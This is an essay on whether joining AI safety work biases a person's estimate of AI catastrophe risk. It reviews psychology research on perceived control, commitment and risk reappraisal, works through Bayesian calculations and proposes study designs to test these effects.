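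*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a famous case study by Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, seemed to show that people kept believing in a catastrophe because of what they had given up for that belief. It describes a small group whose leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted a great flood for December 1954. Some members had left jobs or given away possessions. According to the book, members became more eager to win converts when the flood didn't come.

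In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to show that this account is badly wrong. The group had looked for converts well before the flood was due, and afterwards its members soon abandoned their beliefs and Martin took back her prediction. The researchers who had secretly joined the group had also interfered with it. The case therefore doesn't support the idea that sacrifice makes people hold on to a high estimate of danger. If anything, it suggests that people can drop such a belief quickly once the evidence is plain enough. An AI catastrophe has no set date, so the engineer will probably never face evidence as plain as a flood that fails to arrive on the predicted day.

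### When each motive should win

The engineer's wish to see the work succeed and her wish to justify a sacrifice can affect different estimates, so they need not conflict even though they seem to push in opposite directions. Suppose that when she joins, she thinks the risk would be 20% if nobody worked on AI safety and is 15% with the work being done. A year later, she puts those figures at 30% and 10%. She now thinks that the danger is worse than she believed and that the work against it is going better. Each change makes her choice look more sensible, because she now thinks the work removes 20 percentage points of risk instead of five.

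If a researcher asks her only for the chance of catastrophe as things stand, her answer will have fallen from 15% to 10%. If she takes the question to mean the risk if people do nothing, her answer will have risen from 20% to 30%. The same motives could therefore make her look more optimistic in one survey and more pessimistic in another.

The two motives do conflict over the risk that remains, which has to be low for last year's work to look successful but high enough for next year's work to look necessary. The wish for success probably outweighs the other motive when she is judging a method she developed herself, or when a funder asks what the project has achieved. The wish to justify the sacrifice should matter more if she gave up a great deal, can't easily go back, and has no results to point to. It should be stronger still in an activist who has told the public for years that the danger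 is enormous, since a lower estimate would also mean admitting that she had frightened people unnecessarily. These are predictions from experiments on bets, initiations and essays, and none of those experiments measured beliefs about a catastrophe.

For an engineer who takes a job building the most advanced AI systems, a low estimate of the danger makes her work look harmless and her career sacrifices look worthwhile. Because these motives don't conflict, commitment should lower her estimate more reliably than it lowers the estimate of someone in a safety project. This may not hold if she took the job because she thought the danger was great and wanted careful people to build the systems.

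Researchers could test some of this by asking people for both estimates shortly before they accept a job in AI safety and again within a day or two afterwards. Little new evidence about AI would arrive in that time, and the new hires wouldn't have started work, so learning or real progress would be unlikely to explain a sudden change. A comparison group of people still waiting for an offer would show how much estimates change on their own over the same period. If effort justification plays a part, the estimate of the risk without any safety work should rise most among those giving up the most to take the job.

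## From one's own risk to dangers everyone shares

People often expect to do reasonably well in a country they think is in decline. Galdi, Maass and Robbiani (2020), in *The bright side of pessimism*, call this combination personal optimism and collective pessimism. They cite a 2011 survey in which about 56% of Europeans expected their own finances to stay the same and another 20% expected them to improve. Yet between 41% and 44% thought the economies of their country, the European Union and the world would get worse. Wenglert and Rosén found that people were much more optimistic about their own future than about the world's, and that the two kinds of optimism were only weakly related.

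In a recession, some people lose their jobs while most people's finances change fairly little, so the majority can be right to expect trouble for the country but not much for themselves.

Perceived control might explain the contrast, since people can do a good deal about their own finances but almost nothing about the national economy. Klein and Helweg-Larsen's meta-analysis had already linked perceived control to optimism about personal risks. If it also matters for shared outcomes, people who come to feel they can influence one should become less pessimistic about it. The engineer who joins an AI safety project might lower her estimate of the risk for this reason.

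### How much of the contrast does control explain?

Galdi and colleagues tested this in two studies, with 306 and 384 people from southern Italy who earned between 1,200 and 1,800 euros a month. They randomly assigned participants to think about either their own future or Italy's. Participants then rated their control from 1 to 7 using statements such as "I can do a lot to change important aspects of my life", or the same statement about Italy.

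Next, they rated several risks over the following twenty years on a scale from −3 (far below average) to +3 (far above average). Participants thinking about themselves compared their risks with those of people of their own age and sex. The others compared Italy's risks with those of the mostly rich countries of the OECD in the first study, and with those of similar nations in the second. Some of the risks were economic, such as unemployment and debt. The "general" risks in the first study included divorce and car accidents for oneself, and floods and earthquakes for Italy.

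| | Own future | Italy's future |
|---|---|---|
| Control, first study | 5.00 | 4.11 |
| Control, second study | 5.41 | 4.38 |
| Economic risks, first study | −0.75 | 1.10 |
| Economic risks, second study | −0.64 | 1.02 |
| General risks, first study | −1.32 | 0.60 |
| General risks, second study | −0.56 | 0.71 |

Participants felt more control over their own future and were much more optimistic about it. Galdi and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether this sense of control explained the optimism. The method divides the difference between two groups into a part explained by a third variable and a part that isn't.

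In the first study, people who thought about Italy rated their control 0.89 points lower than people who thought about themselves. With the type of future held constant, each additional point of control went with economic risk ratings 0.11 points lower. The part of the difference that runs through control is therefore:

*0.89 × 0.11 ≈ 0.10*

The total difference in economic risk ratings was 1.85 points, and control accounted for about 5% of it. In the second study, control accounted for about 0.10 points of the 1.66-point difference, or 6%.

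Galdi and colleagues conclude that differences in perceived control drove the contrast between personal optimism and collective pessimism about economic risks. The effect is statistically significant, but this conclusion greatly overstates its size. Perceived control accounts for an estimated 5% of the contrast, and only about an eighth even at the upper end of their confidence interval. Three short questions measure control imprecisely, so the true share may be somewhat larger than 5%, but most of the contrast must have another cause.

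The news may be one reason people are more optimistic about their own lives than about their country, since they know their own circumstances directly but learn about the country largely from reports of things going wrong. People are also more optimistic about their local community than about their nation or the world, which fits explanations based on control and on news equally well.

For the general risks, control explained none of the contrast in either study. Galdi and colleagues suggest that in the first study this may have been because the personal and national events were so different. People who feel influential also have no obvious reason to expect fewer earthquakes. But in the second study, everyone rated the same four problems, including car accidents and heart attacks, either for themselves or for Italy, and control still made no difference.

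The studies also do not show whether people who feel more control over Italy are less pessimistic about it. The mediation analysis combines both groups and assumes that control matters equally in each. The link might come mostly from people who were thinking about their own finances, where more control often means less risk. Galdi and colleagues also assigned people to a topic rather than to a level of control, so participants may have felt powerless over Italy because they were gloomy about it.

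Participants also did not estimate the probability of a shared event. They compared Italy with other countries, so someone who thought every rich country was heading for ruin could still have given Italy an average score. Human extinction doesn't allow such a comparison, because there is no other world to compare ours with.

Participants felt a surprising amount of control over Italy, rating it slightly above the middle of the scale on average, although each was one citizen among about 60 million. The wording may have encouraged this, because one statement was that Italy's future depends "also on me", and a conscientious voter could agree with that without feeling powerful. In the first study, participants with a university degree rated their control over Italy at 4.47, compared with 2.87 for those with the least schooling. If ordinary citizens feel this much influence over a country, an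 engineer could easily feel that she has some influence over the future of AI, but it is much less clear that this feeling would change her estimate of the danger.

### The voter's illusion

Someone can also become more optimistic about a shared outcome without believing that her own contribution matters. A woman deciding whether to vote may know that one vote will not decide the election, but think that people like her tend to behave as she does. If she votes, they are presumably voting too, and her party will probably win.

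Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, called this the voter's illusion. They argued that people choose actions that are signs of a good outcome even when those actions do nothing to cause it. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. The researchers told some of them that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and told the others that such people tolerate it worse. The students' tolerance then changed in the direction associated with a long life. They behaved as if producing the sign could bring about the result, even though keeping an arm in cold water longer doesn't extend anyone's life.

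The second experiment applied the idea to an election. The 315 undergraduates read about an imaginary country. According to *Quattrone and Tversky*, Wikisum's summary of the paper, the country had two parties with 4 million supporters each and another 4 million independent voters. Every student was asked to imagine supporting Party A.

Some students read that the two parties' supporters would turn out in equal numbers, so the independents would decide the result. Others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its supporters to the polls would win. In either case, a student's vote added one vote to Party A's total. But a student could treat her own decision to vote as a sign that Party A would win only when turnout among supporters decided the election.

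More students said they would vote when turnout among supporters was decisive. According to Wikisum, they were also more likely to think their decision would affect what other supporters did.

Such a belief could have a large effect on someone's expectations. If turnout among Party A's supporters rises by one percentage point, the party gains 40,000 votes. Deciding to vote gives a voter almost no reason to become more optimistic if she counts only her own ballot, but much more reason if she takes her decision as a sign that turnout will be even slightly higher.

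Wikisum objects that people may not behave in a real election as they say they would on a questionnaire. Another problem is that the story about turnout might simply have made voting feel more like a duty. A loyal supporter who reads that her party will lose if its supporters stay home may decide to vote without concluding anything about what the others will do. Duty is a less complete explanation given the students' beliefs about their effect on other supporters, but it could still have contributed to the result.

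The engineer could make a similar inference when she joins her project. She might think that if someone like her is prepared to change careers over AI safety, many other engineers must be about to do the same, and that together they will probably solve the problem. Her estimate of a catastrophe could then fall on the day she decides to join, even if she would tell a researcher that her own work will make no difference. A questionnaire about perceived control would miss this completely. (Whether her decision really is good evidence about other people is a separate question.)

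This inference should affect members of a mass campaign more than specialists. A campaign succeeds when many similar people do the same thing, so a member's own decision to join looks like a sign that it will succeed. A specialist in a narrow technical method may know that hardly anybody else could do her job, so her joining implies little about what others will do. The inference can also work in reverse. A campaigner who gives up from exhaustion may assume that others are giving up too, and become more pessimistic than she was before she joined.

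Frenkel and Doob found that Canadian voters questioned just after voting were more confident in their candidate than those questioned just before. The voter's illusion could explain only a small part of this difference, because the people who had not yet voted were already at the polling station to do so. They had nearly the same evidence of their party's turnout as the people who had just voted.

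### People who work close to a hazard

Elections and imaginary risks differ from a danger that people deal with every day at work. Nuclear power plants are a closer comparison, since a serious accident would affect a whole region and a resident could do little to prevent it. Kivimäki and Kalimo (1993), in *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel*, asked 428 plant employees the same questions that earlier surveys had asked the public and industrial workers. Compared with the public, the employees thought that nuclear power plants were safer and that a serious accident was less likely.

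Some people may see less risk simply because they know more. Among 236 employees of two Swedish nuclear plants, those who knew less about radiation saw larger radiation risks in their own jobs, while general anxiety was unrelated to perceived risk. This supports knowledge as an explanation, but what employees know may also depend on the kind of job they have. Temporary workers from outside contractors, for instance, were less satisfied with the safety measures than other employees. If these workers know less and also do more dangerous jobs, they could have good reason to see more risk, whatever they know. The finding also concerns radiation risks in the employees' own jobs, while the public worries mainly about a major accident.

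Selection could produce the same pattern as knowledge. People who fear nuclear power are unlikely to apply for a job at a reactor, and employees who become frightened may leave.

Workers' attitudes to their employer seem to matter as well. Kivimäki and Kalimo found that employees who thought an accident more likely were less committed to the organisation. In a later paper, *Perceived nuclear risk, organizational commitment, and appraisals of management* (1995), employees who trusted top management more and were more satisfied with it also thought the plant was safer. Both papers sampled 428 plant workers, so the two findings may come from the same people.

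Some loyal employees probably do play down the danger. But an employee who has watched managers postpone an inspection has good reason both to trust them less and to think an accident more likely. In that case, the link between trust and perceived safety would reflect what employees had seen.

The effect of feeling in control is harder to separate from the other explanations. If it were large, reactor operators should think an accident less likely than accountants at the same company, who presumably had no great fear of nuclear power when they applied. But the operators also know more about the reactor's safety systems, which could explain even a clear difference between the two groups.

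Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, found large differences in the United States between how laypeople and toxicologists, who assess whether chemicals are poisonous, judged chemical risks. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1995), in *Intuitive toxicology II*, repeated the survey in Canada. The public in both countries paid too little attention to the dose, so a tiny amount of a harmful chemical could seem about as alarming as a large one. Toxicologists learn early in training that the dose makes a great difference, so knowledge probably explains a good part of the disagreement.

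It can't as easily explain why toxicologists disagree with one another. Neil and colleagues found differences between those in industry, universities and government. *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of British toxicologists, found that those in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than those in universities. The Canadian toxicologists' technical judgments also varied with their employer, gender and worldview.

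These experts could disagree because the evidence in their field is often unclear. The American toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people. When the British toxicologists read summaries of several such studies, they disagreed considerably about whether the chemicals were toxic.

A difference in views between scientists with different employers doesn't prove that the employers changed their minds. Someone who distrusts the chemical industry is more likely to look for a job at a university, and a company toxicologist may see many harmless products that never interest an academic. A sense of control could also contribute, because a company toxicologist can sometimes stop a dangerous product before anyone sells it. But a government toxicologist may be able to get the same product banned, so control alone would not explain why toxicologists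 in industry and government differ.

An engineer at a company that builds advanced AI has much in common with these nuclear workers and industrial toxicologists. She knows more about the technology than the public does, she was probably not very frightened of it when she applied, and her employer would prefer it to be safe. The comparison works less well for an engineer on an AI safety project, whose employer exists because people believe that AI is dangerous. She also knows more than the public, but selection and loyalty could both make her estimate of the risk higher than the public's.

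### Feeling better about climate change

Climate change resembles the risk from AI in that many people join efforts against it, and no activist can make the climate safer for herself alone. The danger isn't completely shared, since a rich country can build sea walls that a poor one can't afford. Psychologists have studied how distressed climate activists feel and whether they believe their efforts can succeed, a belief psychologists call efficacy.

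Distress and perceived danger can change independently. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that the world will warm by more than 3°C this century, and lies awake worrying about it. She joins a local campaign group, and after a year she sleeps well because she has made friends there and no longer feels guilty about doing nothing. If she still puts the chance at 40%, activism has eased her distress without lowering her estimate of the danger.

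Schwartz and colleagues (2022) found that young adults who were more anxious about climate change tended to have more symptoms of depression, but the link was weaker among those who took part in collective action, which may reflect this kind of relief. The link was not similarly weaker among those who took individual actions, such as saving energy at home. Being part of a group may have protected the activists, although people less prone to depression may also find it easier to go to meetings. Neither explanation requires the activists to think disaster has become less likely.

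In *Evidence for Motivated Control?*, Hanss, Ogunbode and colleagues (2025) found that people who were more distressed about climate change believed more strongly that they could help, and also did more about it. If perceived control worked here as it seems to for personal risks, people who believed more strongly that they could help would generally be less worried.

Hanss and colleagues explain this with "motivated control", the idea that distressed people have a motive to believe that they can do something. Fear would then produce the feeling of control rather than be reduced by it. Alternatively, people who care a lot about the climate may simply score high on distress, efficacy and action alike. Hanss and colleagues call for experiments and for studies that follow people over time, because a one-time survey can't separate these explanations.

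Such a survey could even hide a calming effect of activism. Suppose people who join a climate group start with an average worry of 8 out of 10, while people who don't join start at 4. Joining lowers the members' worry to 7. A researcher who surveys everyone afterwards will find that members worry much more than non-members, and may conclude that activism makes people anxious when it has calmed them down.

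Answers to a tax question in Galdi and colleagues' studies give some reason to expect worried people to join. Before participants rated any risks, the experimenters told some of them that they were on the third rung of a ten-rung social ladder and others that they were on the seventh, although their incomes were similar. Later, everyone proposed income tax rates for the rich and the poor. Participants placed on the third rung wanted a gap of 29.5 percentage points between the two rates if they had been thinking about Italy, and 24.9 if they had been thinking about themselves. Those placed on the seventh wanted a gap of about 27 points in both cases. Thinking about a gloomy national future seems to have made people who felt poor more willing to support a collective remedy. But the experimenters didn't vary pessimism separately from the topic, so something else about thinking of Italy may have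 had this effect.

In climate research, the best sign that a belief in efficacy might make a shared danger look smaller comes from an experiment with video messages. The videos strengthened viewers' belief that climate action could work, but did not make them more committed to acting. A mediation analysis suggested that the videos may also have made action seem less urgent, which would have cancelled out some of their benefit.

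This evidence is still rather weak. People can think a problem is less urgent because they believe others are dealing with it, without changing their view of what would happen if those efforts stopped. A video that shows solutions working also gives viewers information. Learning that solar power has become much cheaper, for example, gives anyone a good reason to expect less warming. To test the feeling of efficacy by itself, an experimenter would need to strengthen it without telling people anything new about the climate.

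Efficacy messages may also influence people through their emotions. Feldman and Hart, who discuss fear, anger and hope, argue that this is an important reason why such messages might lead people to take part in politics. Hope only requires a person to see that change is possible. After an inspiring speech, a campaigner may feel more hopeful because she now thinks success is unlikely rather than impossible, but her estimate of the danger might hardly change.

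Emotions could nevertheless affect the numbers people give for an AI catastrophe, particularly if those numbers are gut feelings, as Hinton says. In Abele and Hermer's study, sad students rated their own risks higher than students in a neutral mood did. If mood affects estimates of shared dangers in the same way, activism could lower someone's estimate by cheering her up, whether or not she feels in control.

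Galdi and colleagues' results offer a little evidence against this. Participants who learned that they were on the third rung of a social ladder were in a worse mood by the end of the session, while the mood of those on the seventh did not change. Yet the two groups rated Italy's economic risks almost the same, at 1.13 and 1.07 in the first study and 0.99 and 1.06 in the second. But the fall in mood was less than half a point on a ten-point scale, and a year among friends might affect a campaigner's mood considerably more than the ladder affected the participants' mood.

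## How far taking part should lower an estimate

People who take a precaution that works should feel safer afterwards, and the risk-reappraisal hypothesis predicts that they do. Brewer, Weinstein and colleagues (2004) tested this hypothesis in *Risk Perceptions and Their Relation to Risk Behavior*, when a vaccine against Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, became available in the United States.

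In spring 1999, interviewers telephoned unvaccinated homeowners in three northeastern counties where Lyme disease was common. They told people to suppose they would not get the vaccine, and asked whether they were likely or unlikely to catch the disease. Eighteen months later, the interviewers reached 745 of the same people, 46 of whom had since been vaccinated. Of those who had first said "likely", 10% had got the vaccine, compared with 2% of those who had said "unlikely".

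These percentages imply that roughly 85% of the vaccinated people said "likely" at the first interview. At the second, only 22% of them did, compared with 40% of the unvaccinated.

The vaccine was about 80% effective, so vaccinated people were right to feel safer. Brewer, in *Will HPV vaccination cause sexual disinhibition?*, writes that they perceived the change in their risk accurately. The study supports this for the direction of the change but not for its size. Someone whose estimate fell from 55% to 45% and someone whose estimate fell from 60% to 12% would both switch from "likely" to "unlikely", but only the second would have lowered their estimate by 80%.

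The interviewers also changed the question at the second interview, when they no longer asked vaccinated people to imagine going without the vaccine. A woman who had believed all along that she would probably catch the disease without the vaccine, and probably not with it, could have changed her answer because she was now vaccinated, without changing her opinion of the disease or the vaccine. Some of the others may have calmed down, since they started out unusually worried. Brewer, Cuite and colleagues (2007) acknowledge in *Risk Compensation and Vaccination* that few people got the vaccine and that it was not randomly assigned.

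An action should lower an estimate only if it can reduce the danger. Brewer and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray, which can detect lung cancer but doesn't make anyone less likely to get it. Some AI safety work is similar. When an engineer measures how dangerous a new system is, the risk falls only if somebody acts on the result.

People can also undo part of a precaution's benefit. In the 2007 analysis, vaccinated people cut back on tick repellent and light-coloured clothing more than unvaccinated people did, though they were still at least as careful as the unvaccinated. Companies might similarly respond to a new safety method by building riskier systems sooner, and the method would then do less good than its inventors expect.

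### One person's share

The vaccine removed about four-fifths of a person's own risk. If joining an AI safety project cut the risk of catastrophe by as much, the engineer could lower her estimate from 20% to 4%. But everyone faces this danger, and she is one of many people working to reduce it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 people work on AI safety and that together they reduce the risk from 20% to 15%. An equal share of the credit is:

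*5 percentage points ÷ 1,000 = 0.005 percentage points*

Someone who joined and was as effective as the average member could justifiably lower their estimate from 20% to 19.995%. Someone 100 times as effective could lower it by half a percentage point. To justify lowering it to 10%, the engineer would have to achieve twice as much as all 1,000 people together.

The result doesn't depend much on the size of the field. Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If there were only 300 of them, each person's equal share would still be less than 0.02 percentage points.

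A few people may matter far more than the average. An engineer might think she has a 1 in 40 chance of finding a method that removes the whole 20% risk. Even this remarkable belief about herself would justify lowering her estimate by only half a percentage point now, though she could lower it by much more if she later found the method.

Her estimate of the risk should fall less if the project would otherwise have hired somebody nearly as good, because she has added only the difference between her contribution and theirs. It should also fall less if she was already fairly sure last year that she would join, because that year's estimate should have included most of her expected contribution.

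So her own influence can justify almost none of a drop in her estimate from 20% to 10%. A feeling of control could cause the drop without justifying it. If she is right to lower her estimate that far, she must have another reason.

### How strong the evidence must be

Bayes' theorem shows how much evidence would justify a fall to 10%. It is easiest to apply to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An estimate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and an estimate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The engineer therefore has to divide her odds by:

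*(1/4) ÷ (1/9) = 2.25*

What she learned must be 2.25 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is.

Suppose her project tests a safety method that would pass in 90% of the futures without a catastrophe and in 40% of the futures with one. Out of 100 possible futures, 80 contain no catastrophe, and the method passes in 72 of them. It also passes in 8 of the 20 futures with a catastrophe. If it passes, the chance of catastrophe is therefore 8 out of 80, or 10%.

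A ratio of 2.25 is modest, and someone who works on a problem full-time for a year could well find evidence that strong. Weaker results can also add up. If the method would pass in 75% of the futures with a catastrophe, the ratio is only 1.2, and a pass lowers the estimate from 20% to about 17%. Four or five such results would lower it to around 10% if they were independent. But five tests of one method by one team on similar AI systems may provide little more evidence than a single test.

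The method could also have failed. In the original example, it fails in 8 futures without a catastrophe and 12 with one, so after a failure the engineer should raise her estimate to 60%. Before the test, she has an 80% chance of ending up at 10% and a 20% chance of ending up at 60%:

*0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%*

So she should expect her estimate, on average, to stay the same. If she were sure that next year's evidence would lower it to 10%, it should already be 10%.

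So most people in safety projects could become more optimistic without bias, provided that a few became much more pessimistic. But a researcher can't test for bias by checking whether the average stays at 20%, because everyone shares the same future. If no catastrophe is coming, the methods tested in about 90% of such projects will pass. If each member knows only her own project's result, the average of their reasonable estimates will fall to 15%.

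### What others are doing, and what the question assumes

The engineer may also learn how much other people are already doing. Suppose she thinks the risk is 30% if the world responds weakly to it and 5% if the world responds strongly. Her overall estimate is:

*(chance of a weak response × 30%) + (chance of a strong response × 5%)*

Before she joins, she puts the chance of a strong response at 40%, which makes her overall estimate of the risk 20%. At work she meets capable people in companies and governments whose efforts she had never heard of, and she raises that chance to 80%. Her overall estimate falls to 10%, although she thinks the technology is as dangerous as before and may think her own work makes no difference.

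This is a good reason to lower an estimate, but newcomers may also be disappointed. If she had expected thousands of colleagues and found only a planeload, she might cut the chance of a strong response to 20%, which would raise her overall estimate to 25%.

Even if her beliefs haven't changed, she could also give a lower number because she no longer assumes a weak response when she hears the question. Her answer would fall from 30%, which is conditional on a weak response, to 20%, which allows for everything people might do.

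The difference can be large for experts too. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, which allows for the efforts he expects people to make. He thinks the risk would be about twice as high if people carried on as usual.

The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who objects to single estimates of catastrophe partly because "you want action-conditional doom", meaning estimates that depend on what people do. The post recommends giving at least two numbers, one for the risk if developers build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and one for the overall risk. A commenter replies that people will quote the first as if it were the second. The first number also assumes present techniques, but developers will probably use different ones by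 the time they build superintelligence.

Brewer and colleagues found the same ambiguity in questions about illness. They describe two women who both say their risk of Lyme disease is low. One plans to use tick repellent and knows her risk would be high without it. The other doesn't know there are infected ticks in her neighbourhood. An interviewer can tell them apart by asking each woman how likely she is to catch the disease if she doesn't change what she does.

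Researchers could similarly ask the engineer for the risk under a weak response, the risk under a strong one, and the chance of each. If only the chances have changed, she has probably learned something about other people or become more hopeful about them. If her overall estimate has changed but none of these has, she is answering a different question.

### When joining is evidence that others will join

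People who fall for the voter's illusion treat their own choice as a sign of what others will choose, and sometimes they are right to. Suppose the engineer thinks it equally likely that 1% or 3% of engineers like her will move into AI safety. Then she decides to move. Her decision is three times as likely if the true figure is 3%, so she should now give that figure a 75% chance. Her estimate of the share who will move rises from 2% to 2.5%.

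She can learn about the group from her own decision only if she can regard herself as fairly typical of it and the decision surprises her a little. If she has planned the move since university, she learns almost nothing by making it. The evidence is also weak if she already knows what many other engineers have decided. If 20 out of 1,000 have moved, her own move changes the count to 21 out of 1,001.

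Her decision is better evidence if something new prompted it, such as an alarming result that thousands of engineers read on the same day, because her own reaction is then a hint of theirs. An outsider who knew as little about the others could draw the same conclusion from her decision, so being the one who decided gives her no extra reason for optimism.

Even in the favourable case, the effect on her estimate of catastrophe should be small. If a 2% share means the 1,000 people in the earlier example, a 2.5% share means 1,250. The extra 250 would lower the risk by another 1.25 percentage points if they were as useful as the rest, and by less if the best opportunities were already taken. She might also persuade a few friends to follow her, but that counts as part of her own influence.

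### What each explanation predicts

Several explanations predict the same lower number after a year. They differ in what else they predict about the engineer.

| Explanation | When her estimate falls | How she treats news | After she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence or real progress | When she learns of it | Gives good and bad news the weight each deserves | Stays low until new evidence arrives |
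| Feeling of control | When she starts to feel influential | Gives her own project's successes too much weight | Rises as the feeling fades |
| Commitment to the work's success | Around the time she decides | Explains away her project's failures | May move either way |
| A different reading of the question | When she starts to assume that others will act | Treats it as before | Depends on how she then reads the question |
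| A return from unusual worry | Over the following months, even if she doesn't join | Treats it as before | Leaving makes no difference |

If her estimate fell suddenly in the days around the decision, that would count against learning as the cause. It wouldn't necessarily show a feeling of control, because she might feel committed, or take her decision as a sign that others will join. Brewer and colleagues point out that people may lower their estimates because they plan to take a precaution, so a feeling of control could begin before she signs the contract.

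Researchers should also ask someone who works on AI risk about dangers she doesn't work on, such as nuclear war. If she lowers all her estimates at once, she is probably in a better mood, or planning has made her more optimistic in general. If she lowers only her estimate for AI, then new evidence, a sense of control and commitment to the work would each explain the change equally well. Asking about different risks from AI would be more precise. An engineer who works on preventing AI systems from escaping human control has no obvious reason to worry less about criminals using AI to make weapons, unless she has learned something about that too.

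Researchers could study how she weighs news by asking her in advance how each result of a test would change her estimate. Suppose she says that a pass would lower it from 20% to 10% and a failure would raise it to 60%. If the method fails and she raises her estimate only to 25%, she has given the bad news much less weight than she thought it deserved. This avoids the dispute over Sharot's experiments, because she decides what counts as bad news before she hears it. She may still have a good excuse, such as a test that turned out to be badly designed, but people who make such excuses only after failures are probably biased.

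A change in someone's estimate after she leaves is harder to interpret. If it rises again, the feeling of control may have faded, but she may also have quit because the work was going badly. It would be better to study people whose contracts ended on a date fixed long before, though even they may have new motives. Someone who returns to a well-paid job might decide that the danger was never so great, or that nobody could have done anything about it.

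The most useful comparison is still with outsiders who see the same evidence, though even good evidence may not fully persuade them of the engineer's estimate if they started from different beliefs. The outsiders also have to be well informed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Such experts might agree with the engineer's lower estimate without knowing any of her reasons for it.

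Information can change people's estimates quite a lot even if they don't join a project. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, 89 people gave estimates before and after about an hour of talk, discussion and questions. Their average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among those who had previously heard little about the subject, it rose by 12 percentage points, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it. So a study of people who join safety projects would need to compare them with outsiders who have similar background knowledge and receive the same new information.

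Familiarity may also make a danger less frightening. *Learning to live with ticks?* discusses the possibility that people in areas with many infected ticks get used to the risk and come to see the disease as less serious. If the engineer gets used to thinking about extinction, her estimate might slowly fall even if she doesn't feel in control. But the same should happen to a journalist who writes about AI risk every day.

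### Comparing accepted and narrowly rejected applicants

Researchers can't ethically force people into AI safety careers, but they can compare applicants who narrowly won or missed a place on a selective programme. Suppose a fellowship scores its applicants and accepts those with at least 80 points. Applicants with 79 and 81 points are probably much alike in ability and worry, so if their risk estimates differ a year later, the offer is a likely cause.

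Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of University Grants on Student Dropout* (2015) treats it as a small randomised experiment around the cutoff. *The Direct and Spillover Effects of Large-scale Affirmative Action* (2023) used it to study admission to a Brazilian university. It assumes that scores close to the threshold are as good as random, and the findings were similar when the analysis left out the applicants nearest the threshold. A fellowship could improve on this design by drawing lots among its borderline applicants.

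Suppose both groups start at 20%, and a year later the accepted applicants average 12% and the rejected ones 16%. The rejected applicants' four-point drop could come from good news that reached everybody, or from a return to normal after unusual worry. The offer would account for the other four points of the accepted applicants' eight-point drop.

But some rejected applicants will join another project, and some accepted ones will turn the offer down. If 90% of the accepted and 30% of the rejected go on to work on AI safety, the offer changed what only 60% of people did. A four-point difference would then mean that joining lowered estimates by about 6.7 points, provided that the offer affected estimates only by changing who joined. It may well have affected them in other ways, since rejection can make people gloomy or make them decide that the danger is less serious than they had thought.

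Comparing people on either side of a cutoff also misses changes that the cutoff causes among everyone who applies. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) points out that people may adjust their effort because there is a threshold to reach. Applicants to a fellowship may spend months reading about AI risk and imagining their new career. If accepted and rejected applicants lower their estimates by similar amounts during those months, the comparison won't show the change. To detect this, researchers would need a first estimate from people who have shown interest but haven't begun an application, including some who never apply.

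Researchers should collect several estimates at each stage, because a single answer can be unreliable. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord warned that each of the estimates in his book could easily be three times too high or too low. Someone that unsure might say 20% on Monday and 10% on Thursday without having changed her mind. People should also give exact numbers rather than choose a range. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, including 5–20%, so a fall from 19% to 6% would not have shown up.

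The study would have to be fairly large. If applicants' estimates vary as much as AI researchers' did in the 2023 survey, a study that compares only final answers would need about 520 people on each side of the cutoff for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference. If it instead measures the change in each person's estimate, and the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, it would need about 210 on each side. Few fellowships have that many borderline applicants in a year, so several would have to cooperate.

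Even a clear result would show only that joining lowers estimates, not why, because fellows gain information as well as a feeling of control. To separate the two, researchers could pair each fellow with a rejected applicant who is paid to follow the same project. The partner would read the same reports, hear about the same failures and attend the same meetings, but make no decisions. Yarritu used similar pairs to compare treating patients with watching someone else treat them.

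If the fellows and their partners lowered their estimates equally, the most likely explanation would be information. If the fellows lowered theirs further, something about taking part would have to explain the difference. Researchers could then check whether the fellows whose sense of influence grew most also lowered their estimates most. Commitment might still explain some of the difference, but it should begin with the decision to join, so estimates from the first few days would help researchers judge how much.

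## What is known about people who work on AI risk

Nobody seems to have published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe from the same people before and after they joined AI safety work or activism. A feeling of control might explain why their estimates would drop after joining, but they may not drop.

Training programmes could most easily find out whether working on AI risk lowers people's estimates of it. MATS pairs people who want to do AI safety research with experienced mentors. It surveyed its alumni in 2024, and Richards reports that 78% of the 72 who answered were working on AI safety, either for an employer or independently. The full report, *MATS alumni impact analysis*, also quotes alumni on what they did next, such as starting a company or returning to a PhD. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that half of the participants in one of BlueDot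 Impact's AI safety courses completed a project, and 67% attended the eighth session. Neither programme seems to have published any estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

This is understandable, since BlueDot Impact thinks the impact of its courses depends on what alumni do afterwards, and new jobs are easier to count than changes of mind. But answering one extra question on the application form, and again a year later, would take each person about a minute.

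The follow-up would also have to reach people who had left the field. Only 46% of the MATS alumni answered the survey. If none of the roughly 85 who didn't answer worked on AI safety, the share of all alumni working on it would be 36% rather than 78%. An average estimate of catastrophe risk from a survey with a similar response rate could be just as far off.

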